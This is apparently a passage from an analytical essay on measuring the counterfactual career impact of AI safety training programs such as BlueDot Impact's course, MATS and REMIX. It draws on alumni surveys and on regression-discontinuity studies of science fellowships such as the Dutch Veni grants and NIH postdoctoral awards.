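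*2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, goes beyond counting placements. Dewi Erwan, who had run the course with Jamie Bernardi, compared what participants were doing when they applied with what they were doing about two years later. He judged their starting points from their CVs, their experience and the career plans on their application forms. To find out what they did later, BlueDot Impact searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for work motivated by AI safety, and surveyed alumni in January 2024.

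The course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. The cost of each career depends heavily on which careers one counts.

| Who counts | People | Share of 342 | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in AI safety by 2024 | 123 | 36% | £1,200 |
| The increase since the start | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |
| Those who had shown no interest in such a career | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |

The first row is the number a program would advertise if it had no baseline. Eighteen people were already working in AI safety when the course accepted them, which leaves 105. Of these, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to enter the field and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plans. BlueDot Impact compared those plans with what the 20 went on to do, read their survey answers and judged that most of them would not have been in AI safety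 without the course. The review's conclusion, however, credits the course with all 20.

The denominator is also uncertain. The 342 are the people BlueDot Impact offered a place to, and in 2022 it did not reliably know who attended. Some of the 123 may have barely taken part.

A baseline would also be useful for the interpretability fellowships. Conmy and Hanna had both done interpretability research before their fellowships, so neither would count as a new entrant. But some of the 105 would have entered the field without the course.

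The estimate of 20 could be wrong in either direction. Interest in AI grew rapidly between early 2022 and early 2024, and 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes part of the field's growth to that. Someone with no plans in January 2022 might have entered the field anyway after using ChatGPT, which came out that November. But tentative plans often fail, as they did for many of the MATS fellows who finished their extension in 2024. If a quarter of the 85 would never have entered the field on their own, the number who entered because of the course would double to about 41.

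BlueDot Impact claims that it sped up the careers of the 85 and improved their work, not that it brought them into the field. These people said in the survey that they found useful roles sooner and were better prepared for them. The review doesn't estimate how much sooner, but an average gain of six months would add up to about 43 years of work, as much as the other 20 people would do in just over two years. A count of new entrants would therefore leave out the group that could account for the largest part of the benefit.

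BlueDot Impact could improve on these judgements with records it already has. It received 450 applications, and about 108 applicants got no offer. Looking them up in the same way would give a comparison group. If 36% of the accepted applicants and 20% of the others had entered the field, the margin of error on the difference would be about plus or minus 9 points. The groups would still differ in ability and motivation, but probably by less than MATS's fellows and rejected applicants do, since the course accepted three quarters of its applicants.

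BlueDot Impact's newer claims are less informative than its old review. BlueDot now advertises that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of a course. Thomas-Walters criticized this figure in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* because it comes with no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method.

80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of more than 7,000 BlueDot alumni now work full time in AI safety. Assuming the courses made each person around 10% more likely to enter the field, it credits them with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. That 10% is more cautious than the upper estimate in BlueDot Impact's own 2022 review, which credited the course with up to 20 of 123 careers, or 16%. Applying 16% to the 1,000 alumni would give about 160 careers.

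### Asking people in the field what influenced them

In 2023, Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS and BlueDot Impact, surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI, or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI labs and other organizations and some promising people early in their careers. A free-response question asked each person to list the four most important influences on their career. Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 60% named at least one program or organization that her team was funding.

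| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MLAB or REMIX (Redwood Research's training programs) | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely begun, so the low figure for MATS is not good evidence that it had little effect. But the table does show how much can influence a career before a fellowship. Many respondents credited the student group or careers adviser that first interested them in the subject, and a count of fellowships on LinkedIn leaves out those influences.

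The 60% cannot measure the programs' effect, because Coefficient Giving asked only people who had entered the field or looked likely to. To measure that, we would also need to know how many people attended a program and did not enter, and how many entered without attending one. In each of these invented cases, 100 people enter the field, 60 of them had attended a program, and those who attended were otherwise just like those who did not.

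| Case | Attended | Of whom entered | Did not attend | Of whom entered | Program effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 60 (10%) | 4,000 | 40 (1%) | +9 points |
| B | 1,500 | 60 (4%) | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | none |
| C | 3,000 | 60 (2%) | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | −2 points |

A survey of the 100 people who entered would give the same 60% in all three cases, even though the program has no effect in case B and discourages people in case C.

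Respondents to the real survey reported what had mattered to them, so their answers are more informative than attendance would be. In case B, an honest and perceptive respondent might leave the program out. But nobody in case C who lost interest because of a bad workshop would receive the survey. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose made a similar point about the funder's earlier 2020 survey, describing it as "primarily data about success stories". It contained very little about people who had started towards such a career and turned away, or who might have started under other conditions.

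#### The funder's interest

Coefficient Giving was partly evaluating its own grants, and Bergal acknowledges the problems this causes. The funder found some respondents through the organizations it was assessing, and respondents may have thought of its grantees because they knew who was asking. 80,000 Hours, which was the second most common answer, later rounded the result to "over 60%" and left these problems out of its main text.

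The 2020 survey gives some idea of how much question wording matters. Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, invited 242 people whose careers it considered promising, and 217 replied, a 90% response rate that is far higher than MATS achieved. But some of the advisers who suggested names worked at organizations on the survey, and the funder could see who gave each answer.

Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents rated a list of 34 influences, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences themselves. Rose suspected that respondents who were asked whether an organization had helped sometimes answered whether they liked it. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth contradicted themselves by naming a top influence from the list that they had not mentioned earlier. The 60% from 2023 came from a question without a list, which is less prone to this problem.

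### Bergal's case for these programs

Bergal uses the survey but begins with a multiplier argument. If a researcher takes a little time from their own research and brings an equally able friend into the field for the rest of the friend's career, the researcher nearly doubles what they achieve in a lifetime.

She argues that fairly simple efforts change careers again and again, despite the objection that careers are too chaotic for anyone to steer. Two surveys three years apart and many conversations pointed to the same few kinds of influence: student groups, courses and fellowships, events, and certain writers. She thinks people who have followed a subject online for years often begin to consider working on it only when they meet others at a similar stage. Programs and events can have this effect without being exceptionally good, and some students do useful work within a year of getting involved.

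Her argument still works if we discount the survey heavily. Suppose only one in six of the people who named a funded program would have stayed out of the field without it, which is about the proportion BlueDot Impact claimed among its working alumni. The programs would then have brought in 10% of everyone surveyed. In a field this small, that could easily be worth the money, especially if some of those people go on to train others.

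Her figure also avoids the double counting that can happen when programs are counted separately. Someone who named a university group, 80,000 Hours and MATS would count once towards the 60%. How the programs divide the credit matters a great deal for deciding whether MATS or a student group should get the next grant, but not for deciding whether to support this kind of work at all. For that decision, a funder needs to know what would happen without any of the programs.

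Nanda's own history illustrates her argument. At Cambridge he expected to go into finance and found AI safety rather vague. He credits the university's effective altruism group and a call with 80,000 Hours, which persuaded him to gather information instead of waiting until he was certain. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but did three AI safety internships and then joined Anthropic, where Chris Olah mentored him and he discovered that interpretability suited him. If the call made even a small difference, the careers adviser deserves part of the credit for the 50 researchers Nanda had mentored by 2025.

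But Bergal chose her examples after these people had succeeded, and she calls them partly cherry-picked. Two of the nine people she quotes work for Coefficient Giving, and Kidd runs one of its largest grantees. Nobody has published the histories of people who had a similar call and went into finance. Kidd himself ranks seven influences on his career by importance and puts the research phase of MATS last, behind a university group, two books, a workshop, the program's online reading group and an unsuccessful job application.

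#### Gabriel Wu and REMIX

Of the nine, only Gabriel Wu describes attending a program devoted to interpretability. This was REMIX, which Redwood Research ran for a month in the winter of 2022-23 and which focused on mechanistic interpretability. Participants tried to explain particular behaviours of small language models, much as Conmy and his colleagues at Redwood had explained how one such model predicts names.

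REMIX depended on causal scrubbing, a method for testing such explanations. A researcher replaces the internal activity that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right with activity from other inputs, then checks whether the model still behaves the same way. If the behaviour changes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, though passing the test doesn't prove it right. Redwood hoped that a common standard of evidence would let it supervise many newcomers at once. It also said it might hire participants who did valuable research, so REMIX was partly a job trial, like the Anthropic Fellows Program.

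Wu arrived at Harvard as an undergraduate and received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. He joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss the subject, and went to a long workshop in California. That winter he took part in REMIX, which introduced him to the people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. He then applied for an internship at Redwood. He later directed Harvard's AI safety group, worked with the Alignment Research Center and joined OpenAI to work on alignment.

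When Bergal asked what had mattered most, Wu said that the Harvard students had picked him out and kept pushing him to apply for things. He called this "pretty counterfactual" because it made him much more likely to do REMIX. He also mentioned the chance to visit Constellation. His answer is more convincing than general praise for a program because he names the people, what they did and the step it led to. He also gives most of the credit to a student group rather than the more prestigious programs that came later.

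REMIX most clearly affected whom Wu knew and where he applied next. It did not bring him into AI safety, since he was already going to weekly meetings about the risks. It taught interpretability but did not settle what he would work on. MATS now lists him as a mentor from OpenAI's safety team, and interpretability is one of ten areas in his profile. Redwood could reasonably count him as a success, but so could the Harvard group, the workshop and Constellation.

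## Science fellowships measured against rejected applicants

Even detailed career histories like Wu's can't show what someone would have done without a program. Science funders have better evidence because they keep records of rejected applicants, which researchers have used to estimate the effects of early-career awards. The awards in these studies are research grants and postdoctoral fellowships, several of them in medicine and none in AI safety or interpretability.

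### A gap of 11 points that shrank to 3

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, studied 109,624 applications to 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and North America. They tested for the Matthew effect, the idea that early success leads to later success even among equally able people. Of the applicants who won early-career funding, 26% later won a grant for more experienced researchers, compared with 15% of rejected applicants.

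A funder that compared its winners with everyone it had turned down would report that gap of 11 percentage points. Among people who had only just won or only just lost, the rates were 20% and 18%, a difference that Traag and colleagues put at about 3 points before rounding. If the award did as much for the other winners as for those near the line, the gap divides like this:

11 points (observed gap) = 3 points (program effect) + 8 points (selection effect)

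So nearly three quarters of the apparent benefit came from choosing people who would have done better anyway. This share is approximate because only 1,699 people were close to the cutoff. If half were on each side, the margin of error on the 3-point estimate is about 4 points either way, so the true effect could be zero.

The proportions probably don't apply to MATS, since winning another grant is a different outcome from getting a job in AI safety. But even though the rejected applicants here were all researchers who had applied for the same kind of award, simply comparing them with the winners exaggerated the effect almost fourfold. MATS applicants range from undergraduates to published researchers, so selection could distort a simple comparison at least as much.

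### Two Dutch researchers on either side of the line

Most of those 14 programs had no strict cutoff, so Traag and colleagues had to infer who had been close. The Dutch national research council does have one for its Veni grant, which gives recent PhDs €250,000. Every winner has a higher evaluation score than every loser. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers and followed them for years.

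| Outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% | 19 points |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% | 16 points |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% | 9 points |

Winners might get more later grants because they are better researchers, so Bol and colleagues also compared other neighbours in the ranking, such as the third- and fourth-placed losers with the two just above them. If ability explained the results, the chance of a later grant should have risen at those steps too. They found a significant difference in later grants only at the funding line, which is strong evidence that the award caused it.

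The near-winners' lead over the near-losers in later grant money also grew, from about €40,000 after four years to about €180,000 after eight, not counting the Veni itself. The eight-year difference is 40% of the gap between the best and worst applicants.

The 16-point effect is far larger than the 3-point effect across 14 programs. The Veni belongs to the main funding scheme for young Dutch scientists, so missing out on it may do more damage than missing out on one grant among many. Traag and colleagues also found that the effect varied between funders and was less evident at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research. And the first striking result from a single program is often larger than later results.

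MATS was once in a similar position to the Veni, but applicants it rejects can now try the Anthropic Fellows Program and several others, so narrowly missing a place probably does less harm than it used to.

### More papers or more applications?

Winning a Veni did not make people publish more. Publications, citations and the h-index, which combines the two, all rose with an applicant's rank, but none jumped at the funding line. This was true both before and after the competition. So a measurably better research record isn't what helped applicants just above the line get later grants and professorships.

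Near-winners won mid-career grants more often than near-losers partly because more of them tried again. Among those who applied, about 44% of near-winners succeeded (26 out of 59), compared with 25% of near-losers (10 out of 40). If the near-losers had applied as often as the near-winners and still succeeded a quarter of the time, about 15% of them would have won a grant instead of 10%, which accounts for 5 points of the 16-point gap. Lowering the near-winners' application rate to the near-losers' 40% instead accounts for 8 points. Persistence therefore explains between a third and a half of the gap, assuming that the extra applicants would have been as successful as the others.

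The remainder may be a credential effect, in which the earlier award impresses reviewers. Bol and colleagues favour this explanation but acknowledge that winners may instead have had the time and money to write a better proposal. The larger study, by Traag and colleagues, casts some doubt on the credential effect. It used a statistical model that inferred each applicant's quality from citations and review scores. In the model, an earlier award raised an average applicant's chance of applying again within five years from 29% to 36%, but it did not raise reviewers' scores. It may have lowered them slightly, though that result depended on the model's assumptions.

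Both studies found that winners keep applying, but their findings differ on whether reviewers treat winners better. An interpretability fellowship could be a stronger credential than either grant, because a MATS mentor can give an employer a detailed reference, while a later reviewer learns from a Veni only that a committee preferred one proposal to another.

#### Awards that include training

The absence of extra papers is weaker evidence against fellowships than it looks. A Veni pays someone to continue as an independent researcher, and there is no reason to expect money to make someone better at choosing problems. Postdoctoral training is closer to what MATS offers. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, examined every application to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a postdoctoral training grant between 1980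 and 2000. Winning one led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. This implies a similar applicant would have published about five papers without the grant.

Jacob and Lefgren got this result both by comparing applicants on either side of the funding cutoff and by running an ordinary regression, which estimates the difference between winners and losers across the whole sample. The agreement between the two methods suggests that selection did not inflate the regression estimate much. The same check would be useful for MATS, where few applicants are close to any one cutoff. If a regression using the scores MATS already holds matched the result at the cutoff, analysts could have more confidence in using the whole applicant pool.

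*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) measures an outcome more relevant to careers, using NIH's records of people who applied for the same fellowships between 1996 and 2008. A fellowship raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of an R01, the standard grant for running an independent research project, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. That is one additional R01 recipient for every 16 to 22 fellowships.

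The estimate is one additional independent researcher for every sixteen fellowships. This doesn't count the research that fellows did during their fellowships. Rejected applicants could often do a postdoc on a supervisor's grant instead, so the estimate mostly measures the fellowship's effect compared with the next best arrangement.

Two smaller studies found less. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) reports that winners of early-career awards in the United Kingdom went on to raise more research income, as in the Netherlands, but overall their academic output did not otherwise differ. However, women who won an award gained more citations and influence in their field than women who did not. An average effect close to zero can therefore hide a benefit to some people. In Nanda's stream, for example, averaging beginners with experienced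 researchers could hide a large effect on the beginners. Comparing subgroups also produces more false positives, so researchers following up on fellows should name the groups they will compare before anyone looks at the outcomes.

The other study, *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (2014), found that a Russian grant for young medical researchers did not increase their publications, their citations or the number who went on to a higher doctorate, compared with rejected applicants. Pooling the Russian data with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark produced a small effect, but the study attributes it to "maturation", meaning that scientists who already published often were increasing their output faster than others, with or without a grant.

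Maturation would also undermine a simple comparison of fellows before and after MATS. Suppose fellows published two papers each in the two years before the program and four in the two years after, while rejected applicants went from one to two. The fellows' increase was larger by one paper, but both groups doubled their output, so the extra paper could just as well have come from the fellows' head start as from the program.

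### The people who stop trying

In the Netherlands, applicants who narrowly missed a grant applied for the next one less often than narrow winners did, even though their proposals had been almost as good. Bol and colleagues checked whether leaving academia or moving abroad explained the difference, and found that the near-losers had stayed but chosen not to apply. So part of the measured gap between the two groups may reflect harm from losing rather than benefit from winning.

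If rejection discourages people, a comparison with rejected applicants overstates what the program added, because a fellow who had never heard of MATS would not have been rejected. The comparison could also understate it, since some of the people Nanda turned down took up research because of his application task. As a simple remedy for discouragement, Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came. MATS applicants on the waitlist already know this, but those who narrowly failed to reach the mentors may not.

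An award can also look harmful when a study counts only the applicants who persisted. An earlier study of research funding found that people who narrowly lost an early grant and later applied again produced more highly cited work than the narrow winners. A popular interpretation was that failure had made them stronger. Traag and colleagues reproduced the difference, but only among people who applied again. Among everyone near the funding cutoff, citations after the first decision were about the same for winners and losers.

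An invented example shows how this happens. There are 100 near-winners and 100 near-losers, and each group has 50 strong and 50 average researchers. All the winners apply again, but only the strong losers do. Among those who apply again, every loser is strong but only half the winners are, so the losers will have the better record even though losing improved nobody's research.

A follow-up of MATS applicants should include everyone who applied, with zero papers for those who left interpretability. It could repeat the mistake by comparing fellows only with the rejected applicants who now work in the field, since their papers are easy to find. Those applicants are probably the most able and determined of the rejected group.

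In the public reviews published with *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, one reviewer notes that the "setback" effect seems to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund. Another points out a limitation that the paper acknowledges. Its data follow only people who returned to the same funder, so a rejected applicant who won a grant elsewhere looks the same as one who gave up.

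### Which fellows a cutoff estimate describes

All the cutoff results concern people whom the funder nearly rejected or nearly accepted, so they don't show whether the strongest applicants gained more or less than these applicants did. The strongest could have gained less, because other employers would have wanted them anyway, or more, if a good mentor's time is most valuable to someone who can act on the advice at once.

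Traag and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by modelling all applicants, and found that previous winners were more likely to apply again, both near the line and well away from it. That conclusion held at nearly every funder and under a range of assumptions. But it depends on inferring quality from citations and review scores, and a similar model of MATS applicants would have much less data, because many have no publications and mentors' ratings exist only for those who got in.

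The restriction matters more for some questions than for others. If a funder paid for 20 more places at MATS, the new fellows would be people who currently just miss out, so an estimate at the cutoff describes almost exactly the right group. The same estimate is nearly irrelevant for judging what MATS did for Conmy or Gurnee.

Scores also don't always decide who gets an award. At NIH, outside scientists score the applications, and then staff can fund some out of order. In such cases, analysts divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in people's chances of getting the award:

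effect = (outcome just above − outcome just below) / (share with award just above − share with award just below)

Suppose 80% of applicants just above a score cutoff get a fellowship, and 30% of those just below it do. If the two groups' career success rates differ by 3 percentage points, we divide by the 0.5 difference in fellowship rates to get an effect of 6 points. This effect applies only to applicants whose score decided whether they got a fellowship. The calculation also assumes that being above the cutoff affects careers only through the fellowship.

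Dividing by the increase in the chance of a fellowship also multiplies the margin of error. If passing MATS's noisy score cutoff raised that chance by only 15 percentage points, the margin would grow nearly sevenfold.

### Three months in a small field

The Dutch grant, the Veni, was also much larger than a MATS place. A Veni is worth €250,000, while MATS pays a fellow about $19,000 in cash over three months, plus housing and computing. If an award's effect depends on its money and time, a short fellowship should have a much smaller effect. But the Dutch results suggest that winning can change a career without changing the winner's output, and such an effect need not depend on the length of the award. An extension brings MATS closer to the NIH fellowships, at least in the time fellows have to produce papers.

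Bol and colleagues needed at least ten years to see who became a professor, and the gap in grant money between funded and rejected applicants was much smaller at four years than at eight. Interpretability researchers can change jobs several times in that period. If fellowships only sped up careers, fellows' lead over rejected applicants would shrink over the years instead of growing. Checking the same applicants after 18 months and again after four years would help to distinguish faster careers from a lasting effect, which a single follow-up cannot do.

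The Dutch comparison may also overstate the Veni's effect because of displacement. The budget limits the number of mid-career grants, so awarding a Veni doesn't create another mid-career grant. In the extreme case, every extra grant for a narrow Veni winner comes from a narrow loser. For every 100 people in each group, 26 winners and 10 losers got mid-career grants, 36 in total. Without the Veni, those 36 grants might have been split evenly, 18 to each group. The award would then have raised the winners' rate by 8 percentage points, half the measured gap, and added nothing to the total.

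In practice, much of the loss would have fallen on other applicants, because many people besides the fellows and those who narrowly missed a place compete for these grants. Mechanistic interpretability had only about 50 posts in early 2024, so those two groups would often have applied for the same ones. The gap between them would therefore have been an especially poor guide to what the field gained.

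The field's small size also limits the effects a study could detect. Suppose MATS had an effect of 7 percentage points, about the size of the NIH fellowships' effect on later awards, and 60% of applicants near the cutoff would have had a career in the field anyway. A study would need about 360 people on each side of the cutoff for a margin of error of 7 points. But 360 fellows is more than half of all the fellows MATS has had, and most of them were far from a cutoff.
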